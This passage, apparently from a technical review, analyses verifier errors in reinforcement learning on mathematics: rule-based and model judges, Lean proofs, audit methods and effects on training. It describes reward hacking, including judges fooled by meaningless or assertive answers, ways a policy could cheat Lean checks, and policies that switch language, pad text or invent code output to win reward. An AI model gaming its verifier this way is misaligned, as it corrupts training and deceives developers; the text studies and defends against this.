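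Training with general-verifier on the Principia Collection left the policy worse than before, although this judge agreed with people on 82.7% of the 168 disputed answers. The paper concludes that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do great harm. The kind of error probably matters more than the number of errors, because a policy can learn to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Accuracy counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally. The reported precision and recall imply that general-verifier accepted 83 of the disputed answers, 14 of them wrong, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 71, two of them wrong, with nearly the same recall.

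### Prompted and trained judges

A developer can prompt a general language model to judge answers or fine-tune a model on labelled comparisons. Published results conflict on which works better. Five prompted models agreed with people on 92% to 95% of the 168 disputed answers, while four fine-tuned judges agreed on 82% to 92%. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters and no fine-tuning for judging, narrowly beat a fine-tuned judge with 32 billion. But in the tests by Chen and colleagues, fine-tuned judges matched or slightly beat GPT-4o.

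*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared trained judges with general models on 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the responses, and specialists labelled them. The trained judges were generally more accurate but rejected more correct answers in unfamiliar forms. The general models accepted a wider range of answers, including more wrong ones.

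Test conditions can decide a comparison between judges. In one of the four settings in *VerifyBench*, judges saw only the boxed answer and could write at most eight tokens. Models that reason before giving a verdict ran out of tokens, and some scored zero because they never gave a verdict. This setting suits xVerify, which replies with a single word.

A trained judge's accuracy also depends on how closely new answers resemble its training data. One xVerify model with 9 billion parameters scored 94.7% on mathematics questions from datasets excluded from its training. In *VerifyBench*'s short setting, the same model scored 96.5% in chemistry, 91.8% in physics and 89.2% in biology. Its overall score was 89.1%, which implies about 79% in mathematics if the four subjects count equally. A developer should therefore test a judge on answers to the questions it will grade during training.

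Judges of both kinds can also give inconsistent verdicts. Equality is transitive, so if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Comparing canonical forms always satisfies this rule, but GPT-OSS-120B sometimes broke it when comparing the eight attempts at each Principia problem in pairs. The researchers overruled a match when too few of the other answers supported it, and kept a problem only if at least five of the eight attempts then formed one group. A similar check can help in training, because the rollouts in a group answer the same question. If the rules can prove two rollouts' answers equal but the judge accepts only one of them, at least one verdict is wrong.

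### Judges that accept answers without content

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. Huang and colleagues paired 471 DeepScaleR questions and their references with 13 kinds of worthless answer, including meaningless symbols, random text and openings that assert that the answer is right. The table shows how often several judges accepted them.

| Judge | Meaningless symbols | Random text | Assertive openings |
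|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| The same model after fine-tuning as a judge | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| general-verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

In one recorded verdict, the fine-tuned judge accepted a single stray symbol as a match for the reference answer 0.3. Its written reasoning described the symbol as a set containing 0.3 and treated a set with one number as equivalent to that number. The reference was in the judge's prompt, and the judge apparently used it to fill in the missing answer.

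Larger models are usually harder to fool, but not always. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0% of the worthless answers across all 13 kinds, ten times as many as the general model of the same size. Huang and colleagues had already instructed the judges without special training to reject nonsensical answers, so a warning in the prompt is probably not enough.

Huang and colleagues distinguish generative judges, which write out reasoning before the verdict, from discriminative judges such as xVerify, which give only the verdict. They suggest that a misleading answer can steer a generative judge's written reasoning, and that a discriminative judge avoids this problem because it writes none. Their comparison cannot establish this, because xVerify also differs from the other judges in its base model and training data. Isolating the cause would require training the same base model on the same examples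 twice, once to reason before the verdict and once to give only the verdict.

Fine-tuning the DeepSeek judge for accuracy halved its acceptance of random text but made it more likely to accept symbols and assertive openings. xVerify, by contrast, stayed resistant to such inputs through a full training run. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of what GPT-4o would have given. The policy trained with xVerify scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 20.4% for the best policy from the other runs, so using the more robust judge did not reduce accuracy on that test.

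Rules can also protect a judge from meaningless responses. If the reference is a formula, the verifier can require the response to parse as a mathematical expression before passing it to the judge, which stops most random text and stray symbols. Another option is to have the language model only rewrite the response in standard notation, without access to the reference, and let the rules compare the two. The model then cannot copy the reference into an empty answer, although it could still solve the problem itself if it is given the question.

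### Proofs that two answers are equal

A judge's verdict is an opinion that the verifier has to trust. A proof is something it can check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small program at its centre, the kernel, checks every step. To use it, the verifier turns the two answers into a theorem. For the pair of logarithms that gave SymPy trouble earlier, the theorem would say

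```
2 * Real.log (√2 + √3) = Real.log (5 + 2 * √6)
```

The policy or a second model then supplies the proof, here by squaring √2 + √3. Current language models write far longer Lean proofs than this one. If the kernel accepts the proof, the equality follows from Lean's axioms, whoever wrote it. A policy can earn a reward by fooling a judge, but not by fooling the model that writes the proof, because the kernel rejects a faulty proof.

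This guarantee requires the verifier to control the theorem statement. A policy that chose its own statement could earn the reward by proving something trivial, such as 1 = 1. A policy could also add the desired equality as an axiom, or use Lean's placeholder for unfinished proofs. The verifier should therefore write the statement itself, accept only the proof from the model, and have Lean list the axioms the proof uses.

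A missing proof does not show that an answer is wrong, since the model may have failed to find one. A proof that the answer differs from the reference would show this, but for numbers, interval arithmetic usually provides such a proof with less computation. Proofs of equality are therefore most useful when answers agree numerically but the symbolic tests cannot match them. In practice, they add little for constants that agree to 50 digits, but more for formulas with absolute values or several cases, where test points can miss a difference.

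Even a correct proof can certify a wrong answer if the formal statement does not mean what the response meant. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so its mathematics library fills the gaps by convention. Division by zero gives 0, the real square root of a negative number is 0, and the real logarithm of a negative number is the logarithm of its absolute value. Under these conventions, one can prove

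$$2\log(\sqrt2-\sqrt3)=\log(5-2\sqrt6)$$

In ordinary mathematics, the two sides differ by $2\pi i$. A response of 1/0 would likewise match a reference of 0. To prevent such matches, the verifier can also require proofs that every denominator is non-zero, every logarithm has a positive argument, and every real square root has a non-negative argument.

The choice of number type can cause similar errors. If the verifier declares both answers as natural numbers, Lean rounds quotients down, and 7/2 = 3 becomes a theorem. A parser that reads $2\tfrac12$ as 2 × ½ would lead to a valid proof that the answer equals 1. The kernel would accept both proofs because it checks them only against the formal statements it receives, not against the original answers.

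Proving that the response equals the reference answer may also be insufficient. For a factoring question, the verifier would also need a proof that the response is a product of factors that cannot be split. It could instead formalise the whole question and require a proof that the response answers it, which would also expose a wrong reference answer. But most questions are in prose, so a language model would usually have to translate them, and a proof can be valid even if the question was mistranslated. Comparing two answers needs much less translation, and a parser with fixed rules can often do it.

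## Measuring a verifier's false negatives and false positives

Rules and judges both make mistakes, and a developer cannot tell how many from the average reward during training. The developer can measure these errors by having a more reliable judge, human or machine, check the verifier's verdicts on real responses, or by building pairs of answers so that the right verdict is known in advance.

### Relabelling real responses

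Xu and colleagues rechecked answers rejected by Prime Verifier, the rule-based program that they later combined with TinyV. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B first answered each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math four times. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then judged each of these. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if both models accepted it, and 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) met this criterion.

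A hand check of 200 of the 87,000 answers that both models accepted found one mistake, an answer with a missing part. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The check did not cover the other 139,000 answers, which at least one model had rejected. If 5% of those were also correct, the share of correct answers among all 226,000 would be about 42%.

The researchers sorted the causes into seven classes with 31 subcategories and had Grok-3-mini assign the affected problems to them. Differences in wording were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation. The table gives an example of each class.

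| Class | Reference answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | `f(x) = 2 x` | `f(x)=2x` |
| Notation | $(-\infty,-5)$ | $k<-5$ |
| Equivalent expressions | $2^{-2/3}$ | $\frac{1}{\sqrt[3]{4}}$ |
| Form of a number | $6\frac{1}{64}$ | 6.015625 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
| Choice of symbols | $P(x)$ | $p(x)$ |

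School mathematics is enough to settle every published example, so undecidability plays no visible part in these errors. Some examples are debatable. One counts 1.3% as correct when the reference answer is 1.27%, but 1.3% is wrong if the question asks for two decimal places. The number of false negatives therefore depends partly on how lenient the two models were.

### Why 38.5% is not the false negative rate

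The 38.5% is easily mistaken for the false negative rate, but it is a share of rejected answers, not of correct ones. Xu and colleagues' own abstract applies the 38% to all the model's responses, and Xin mentions a false negative rate near 38% in the literature, which is probably the same figure.

A rough conversion is possible with four assumptions:

- Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make 1,000,000 responses.
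- The 774,000 responses outside the audit all had a boxed answer that Prime Verifier accepted.
- All of those accepted answers were correct.
- The two models labelled the rejected answers correctly.

There were then 774,000 + 87,000 = 861,000 correct answers, and the false negative rate is

$$\frac{87{,}000}{861{,}000}\approx10.1\%$$

The second assumption is the weakest, because some responses probably hit the length limit before giving a boxed answer. The rate would be 11.4% if 100,000 responses had neither a box nor a correct answer, and 13.2% if 200,000 did.

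The share of wrong rejections also depends heavily on how good the policy is. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, and the verifier has false negative rate $f$ and false positive rate $b$, then the share of rejections that are wrong is

$$\frac{pf}{pf+(1-p)(1-b)}$$

The table shows this share for a verifier with a false negative rate of 10% and no false positives.

| Policy's true accuracy | Share of rejections that are wrong |
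|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 86% | 38% |
| 95% | 66% |

A strong model gives few wrong answers on fairly easy problems, so correct answers make up a large share of those the verifier rejects. In an audit of a weak model, that share would be much smaller, even though the same verifier would reject the same fraction of correct answers.

### Precision and recall of rule-based verifiers

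Huang and colleagues relabelled both accepted and rejected responses, so they could measure recall directly. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 responses from several models, and had GPT-4o compare each response with the reference answer. They then checked GPT-4o's judgments against human judgments on 1,000 of these examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.93.

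The table gives the recall of three rule-based verifiers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last column is the general science dataset.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

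The average false negative rate on mathematics is between 7% and 14%, depending on the verifier. The estimate of about 10% for Prime Verifier falls within this range.

The same study also shows how much the two measures can differ. One baseline judge guessed at random on the answers Math-Verify had not accepted, so its precision estimates the share of those answers that are correct. That precision was 24% on MATH and 7% on DeepScaleR, although Math-Verify's false negative rates on the two datasets were close, at 4.9% and 6.5%.

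All three verifiers had a precision of about 99% or higher on the four mathematics datasets, but they could still have accepted more than 1% of wrong answers, because the false positive rate also depends on how many responses were wrong. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 87.7%. If 700 of 1,000 responses were correct, it would have accepted 614 of them and about 7 wrong answers, a false positive rate of about 2.5%. If 900 were correct, it would have accepted 789 of them and about 10 of the 100 wrong answers, a rate of almost 10%. With so few wrong acceptances, GPT-4o's labelling mistakes could also change the result considerably.

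Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Cai and colleagues that reports false negative and false positive rates on MATH-500. A rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model-based verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. For 1,000 responses, half of them correct, the rule-based verifier would make 52 errors, all rejections of correct answers. The model-based verifier would make 249 errors, 168 of which would reward a wrong answer.

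Although the three studies used different verifiers, models and problems, they all found that rule-based verifiers reject about one in ten correct answers and rarely accept wrong ones. No comparable figure exists for judges as a class. Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, with the opposite weakness. In a test that used artificially corrupted responses as the wrong ones, it accepted only 2.0% of them but rejected 39.2% of correct responses.

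### Building cases with a known verdict

Xin's September 2026 audit tested verifiers without any relabelling, using a technique that software testers call metamorphic testing. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or writing `\dfrac` for `\frac`, so any rejection by the verifier is a false negative. Other rewrites do change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, so any acceptance is a false positive.

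Xin applied 43 rewrites to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts on the results from four verifiers. About 3,000 of the answers came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers from those datasets. The cascade in the table compares text, then numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.01%, then expressions in SymPy. The string normaliser, a program that tidies text, derives from the one in *DeepSeekMath*.

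| Verifier | Equivalent answers accepted | Coverage | Accepted when it gave a verdict | Accepted, real reference answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% | 57.5% |

Xin scored each of the four programs only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so their scores, which range from 53.8% to 95.2%, are not a ranking. Math-Verify, for example, was tested on 31,266 cases in its LaTeX setting and 22,953 in its plain setting. Excluding the generated answers also changes the order, putting the cascade slightly ahead of the string normaliser.

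The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the 31,266 pairs of equivalent answers. Some disagreement is expected because about 8,300 of the pairs contain LaTeX fractions, sets and other forms that the plain setting is not meant to read. Xin's rejection rates imply that those pairs account for at least 46% of the disagreements. On the pairs that both settings should handle, they disagree at most about 37% of the time, which is still a high rate for two settings of the same library.

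Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain setting. Both settings accept a fraction such as ½ written in LaTeX but reject it when a full stop or line break follows. Xin concludes that fixing most of the errors requires better text clean-up rather than better mathematics. The percentages exaggerate the importance of whitespace and punctuation, because half of the cases in the LaTeX setting tested them. That setting rejected about the same share of the 15,704 whitespace and punctuation cases (37.2%) as of the 634 cases involving sets (37.5%), but sets contributed only 3.8% of its failures because the audit contained so few of them.

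The test with numbers off by one has a similar problem. Three of the verifiers rejected every wrong number. The cascade rejected every wrong number whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more, as its relative tolerance implies. Its false positive rate of 16.0% is therefore just the share of test items with references of 10,000 or more.

### Answers without a verdict

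In Xin's audit, the cascade never rejected an equivalent answer. Whenever it failed to accept one, it had crashed, been unable to parse the answer or run out of time. It returned no verdict on any of the 634 sets or the 2,062 unreduced fractions. A developer who saw only the 87.3% acceptance rate might try to improve the equality test, when the fault is in the parser.

Coverage matters for false positives too. A program that crashes on every set accepts no wrong sets, so its false positive rate on sets is 0% if crashes count as rejections. Xin reports such a rate as not applicable. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study that generates test answers automatically to find faults in verifiers, does the same for the false negative rate when a test set contains no correct answers, because the denominator is zero.

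Verifiers' accuracy figures are not comparable when they judge different shares of the answers. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had people label 5,556 real responses by Qwen2.5-1.5B. A numerical comparison was right on 98.2% of the answers it judged, but it judged only 30.9% of them. A text comparison that ignored spacing and some LaTeX differences judged every answer and was right on 89.5%. Numbers are the easiest answers to compare, so the numerical comparison may have been more accurate because it skipped harder answers. A fair test would score both methods on the same answers.

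For training, the developer also needs the acceptance rate over all inputs if answers without a verdict earn a reward of 0, as in MathRubric.

### Judge errors and unnatural frequencies

Relabelling is only as good as the judge. Suppose the judge accepts a share $s$ of the correct answers among the verifier's rejections and a share $t$ of the wrong ones. If the true share of correct answers is $q$, the audit will report

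$$o=sq+t(1-q)$$

With $s$ = 90% and $t$ = 2%, the error is small when the true share is 38.5%, which the audit would measure as 35.9%. But on hard problems, where perhaps 2% of the rejected answers are correct, the measured share would be 3.8%, nearly double the true one. Someone who labels a sample by hand can estimate $s$ and $t$, then calculate the true share from the measured share $o$ as $q=(o-t)/(s-t)$. The sample must include answers that the judge rejected, because the correct answers it missed are among them.

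Requiring two judges to agree, as Xu and colleagues did, lowers $t$ but also $s$. It helps less than it would if the judges' errors were independent, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Built cases need no judge, but their frequencies are artificial. The overall false negative rate is a weighted average,

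$$f=\sum_c w_c f_c$$

where $f_c$ is the rate for answers of type $c$ and $w_c$ is the share of correct answers that have this type. Xin's audit measures each $f_c$ precisely, but its weights come from the choice of rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation had a weight of one half and contributed 18.7 of the 20.1 percentage points that Math-Verify lost in the LaTeX setting. In the follow-up study, trailing whitespace was the main feature of the answer in about 7% of the groups of rollouts. With a weight of 7%, the same rejection rate would contribute 2.6 points.

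The two methods therefore complement each other. A developer can count how often each answer type occurs in a sample of real responses, then apply the error rates measured on constructed cases to each type. This still leaves out any form of answer that nobody thought to construct, such as "odd" in place of a full sentence, which a developer can find only by examining real responses.

### Finding wrongly accepted answers

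An audit of rejected answers cannot find false positives, and training records do not help much, since a wrongly accepted answer earns the same reward as a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, showed that the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect these errors. To find them, someone has to check a sample of the accepted answers against another source.

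A random sample of accepted answers has to be large when errors are rare. If a reader checks 300 and finds none wrong, the true share of wrong answers could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. Likewise, a verifier that rejected all 100 wrong answers in a test could still have a false positive rate of 3%.

A developer can find false positives more efficiently by running a stricter verifier alongside the lenient one and reading the answers that only the lenient one accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* counts these answers as candidates for exploitation. Errors will be much more common among them than among all accepted answers, so the developer has to weight the results by how often such disagreements occur before quoting an overall rate.

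### How many problems to sample

A verifier often makes the same mistake on several responses to one problem, because the responses share a form. Xin's follow-up measured this in 24,998 groups of eight rollouts and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. By the standard formula from survey sampling, eight rollouts then carry as much information about the error rate as

$$\frac{8}{1+7\times0.53}\approx1.7$$

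independent ones. Suppose an audit finds a false negative rate of 10% among 8,000 correct responses, eight to each of 1,000 problems. Treating them as independent gives a margin of error of ±0.7 points, but the correlation widens it to about ±1.4. Xin calculated the correlation from the verdicts of rules, without the human labels, and differences in difficulty between problems may explain part of it, so 1.7 is only a rough guide. An audit gets more from one response to each of many problems than from many responses to a few.

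### How the rates change during training

The policy's answers change during training while the verifier's code stays the same, so the weights $w_c$ in the weighted average above change but the rates $f_c$ stay fixed.

A verifier's error rates can change during training. The false negative rate falls as the policy learns the format that the verifier accepts, but rises if the policy begins to solve harder problems with more complicated answers. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on two DeepSeek reasoning models and was higher on weaker models. The false positive rate can rise much faster, because each wrongly accepted answer makes similar answers more likely. A flaw that affects one wrong answer in a thousand at the start could affect most wrong answers later.

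Few studies have directly measured verifier errors during training. Xu and colleagues found that by the end of training, 46.7% of the problems had produced at least one false negative with Qwen2.5-7B, and 50.5% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These cumulative shares can only rise, so they do not show that the rate of false negatives increased. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that judged answers without a reference answer and correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They treat it as a hypothesis that verifiers with a reference answer also become worse at rejecting wrong answers as the model producing them gets stronger.

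Huang and colleagues monitored drift by having GPT-4o mark the policy's new responses to 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint. With their fine-tuned judge, the training reward diverged from the reward based on GPT-4o's marks after about 450 steps. Comparing averages can miss errors that cancel out. If half of the responses are correct and the verifier has a false negative rate and a false positive rate of 10% each, its average reward is still correct. The developer should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

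### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol, and Xin's two studies add several items to it. A useful report of a verifier's errors would include:

- the verifier's name and version, its extraction settings, the version of its parsing software and its time limit
- the numbers of correct and wrong answers that it accepted, rejected and failed to judge, from which readers can calculate any of the measures
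- the policy and the problems that the responses came from, with separate results for the start and the end of training
- who or what labelled the responses, and how often those labels agreed with people
- the number of problems as well as responses, with a margin of error that allows for several responses to one problem
- error rates for each type of answer, and for numbers of different sizes
- for a model-based verifier, how often it accepts empty or meaningless answers.

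The counts matter most because some methods for correcting the reward take the error rates as inputs. Entering the share of rejections that were wrong as the false negative rate would make the correction far too strong.

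## What verifier errors do to training

A policy trained with a faulty verifier can end up as good as one trained with a perfect verifier, or it can lose the ability to do the task. The outcome depends partly on the verifier's error rates and partly on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### The expected reward

An error is random if, once we know whether an answer is correct, nothing else about the question or the response affects the chance of a wrong verdict. Let $f$ be the false negative rate and $b$ the false positive rate. A wrong answer then earns an average reward of $b$, and a correct one earns $1-f$. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

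$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]=b+(1-b-f)\,c$$

The slope $J=1-b-f$, known as Youden's index, is the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer. The constant $b$ is part of every rollout's expected reward, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

A rule-based verifier that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones has $J=0.89$. The MATH-500 error rates from Cai and colleagues give $J=0.90$ for their rule-based verifier and $J=0.50$ for their model-based one.

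GRPO also divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards, including those the verifier assigns in error. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of a correct answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$. The table applies this formula to large groups. Both faulty verifiers have $J=0.9$.

| Policy's accuracy on the problem | No errors | 10% false negatives | 10% false positives |
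|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 4.34 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.56 | 4.34 |

On the hardest problem, false positives nearly halve the difference, while false negatives barely change it. Of 100 answers to that problem, 5 are correct and 95 are wrong, so a verifier that accepts a tenth of the wrong ones rewards almost twice as many wrong answers as correct ones. On the easiest problem, false negatives reduce the difference more than false positives do.

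### Positive, zero and negative J

In the simplest version of their analysis, Rad and colleagues assume that the policy has one correct and one wrong way to answer a problem. If $w$ is the probability of the wrong one and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

All the other factors are positive while $w$ is between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ determines whether $w$ falls or rises. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts without improving. A smaller positive $J$ only slows learning, so training with $J=0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. At $w=1$ nothing changes, because the policy never finds the correct answer and the algorithm has no correct answers to reinforce.

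This result changes if the algorithm penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point, as GRPO normally does. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller $J$ leaves more wrong answers there, however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors reduced performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points with such a penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. That study also left out GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which may account for part of the drop.

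To test their predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B without the penalty on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random and trained five models for each setting. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the trained models solved at the first attempt. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
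|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, including the near-total loss of ability at $J=-0.1$. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, so they do not show whether the policies with a positive $J$ would eventually have reached the same accuracy.

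At $J=0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formula for the late stages of training, but that formula predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives. The difference between the advantages of correct and incorrect answers explains the result better. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, this difference is 1.56 with 70% false negatives and 0.68 with 70% false positives.

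Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found much greater tolerance in mathematics. They flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without flips. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, it did not learn. But according to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. The theory predicts slow learning at that value rather than collapse, so a positive $J$ does not guarantee that training will work in practice.

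### Groups that lose their only correct answer

The formula for large groups understates the harm that false negatives do in small ones. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct and the verifier rejects 40% of correct answers, every reward is 0 in 40% of such groups, and the policy learns nothing from them. If two rollouts are correct and the errors are independent, the verifier rejects both in 16% of groups. With the correlation of 0.53 that Xin measured within groups, this rises to about 29%.

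Hard problems lose the most training signal because their groups seldom contain a second correct answer. With independent errors at the same 40% rate, a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time loses about 36% of the groups that would have provided a training signal, while a problem that it solves half the time loses about 5%.

Xu and colleagues measured this loss during training by having language models recheck the rollouts that Prime Verifier had scored. Early in training, the language models found at least one correct rollout for 65% of the problems, but Prime Verifier found one for only 50%, so it rejected every correct rollout on the other 15%. This gap shrank later in training, when more groups contained several correct answers. On average, false negatives made up about 20% of rollouts. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so the loss may be smaller on easier ones.

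False negatives can also give different advantages to rollouts that are all correct. If all eight rollouts are correct and the verifier rejects one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. The update then pushes the policy away from whatever distinguishes the rejected response. If the verifier always rejects the same notation, repeated updates teach the policy to avoid it.

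### Errors that follow a pattern

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random from systematic errors, following *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). A systematic error depends on a property of the response, such as its notation or a particular word. The policy can learn to produce or avoid that property, so the error rate can change during training even though the verifier does not.

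Egashira and colleagues studied such errors using addition and subtraction of decimals (for example, 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756), which a program can mark perfectly. They built specific faults into the verifier and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four rollouts per problem. Every problem was new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The table shows each trained model's accuracy on 500 further problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

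| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers containing `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
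| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers call these outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up close to the accuracy it would have reached with a perfect verifier. In a plateau, it improves and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, it loses the ability it had. Repeating the main runs with three random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a shorter set of runs with a 32-billion-parameter model.

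Random errors mostly caused delays, though OLMo3 was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

### Changing format or language to satisfy the verifier

When trained with a perfect verifier, the models commonly wrote `\[`, which opens a displayed formula in LaTeX. When the verifier rejected every response containing `\[`, the models stopped using it and then learned arithmetic almost as well as they had with the perfect verifier. The opposite rule, which rejected correct answers without `\[`, hardly affected Qwen3 but left OLMo3 at 84.6%.

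In an extreme version of the test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant almost all correct answers. Qwen3 then learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3 added repetitive English words to its responses, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. In both cases the false negative rate fell quickly, and accuracy rose after a long delay.

Gupta and Joshi report a milder case from ordinary training, where policies began to put their answers in boxes to satisfy Math-Verify. Boxing answers is harmless, but a model that switched languages would be much less useful to an English speaker even if its arithmetic were perfect, and accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

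A policy can adapt in this way only if the verifier accepts some form of the answer and the policy occasionally produces it. The cascade in Xin's audit could not judge any of the answers that were sets. If it treated these failures as rejections, a policy could not earn a reward on any question whose answer had to be a set, and its accuracy on those questions could at best stay the same.

### Plateaus and collapses

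False positives make the accepted mistakes more common, because training rewards them. When the verifier accepted answers within 10% of the right value, the models soon learned to land within that range. By about step 50, almost every rollout earned a reward, so most groups of rollouts had identical rewards and learning stalled. Accuracy did not collapse, because correct arithmetic also earned the reward.

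Real verifiers use much smaller tolerances, but these can also harm training. Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already produce nearly correct answers. With a relative tolerance of 0.01%, its accuracy stayed flat throughout training, and with every larger tolerance they tried, it fell. The cascade that accepts off-by-one answers above 10,000 also uses a tolerance of 0.01%. The problem is worse for sums of long decimals than for typical competition answers, because an error in a late digit easily falls within the tolerance.

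False positives triggered by a word do more damage when rewarding that word also reinforces a way of answering that rarely works. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models began with the word and then solved most problems properly. When it was "python", they wrote Python code and made up its output because they had no way to run it. For the sum above, one response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

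To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$ as

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^*$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that response $i$ would receive from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that responses containing the trigger are more often correct than others in their group.

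They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, using a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase. The table shows four examples with OLMo3.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
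| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared less than half as often, and it did almost no harm.

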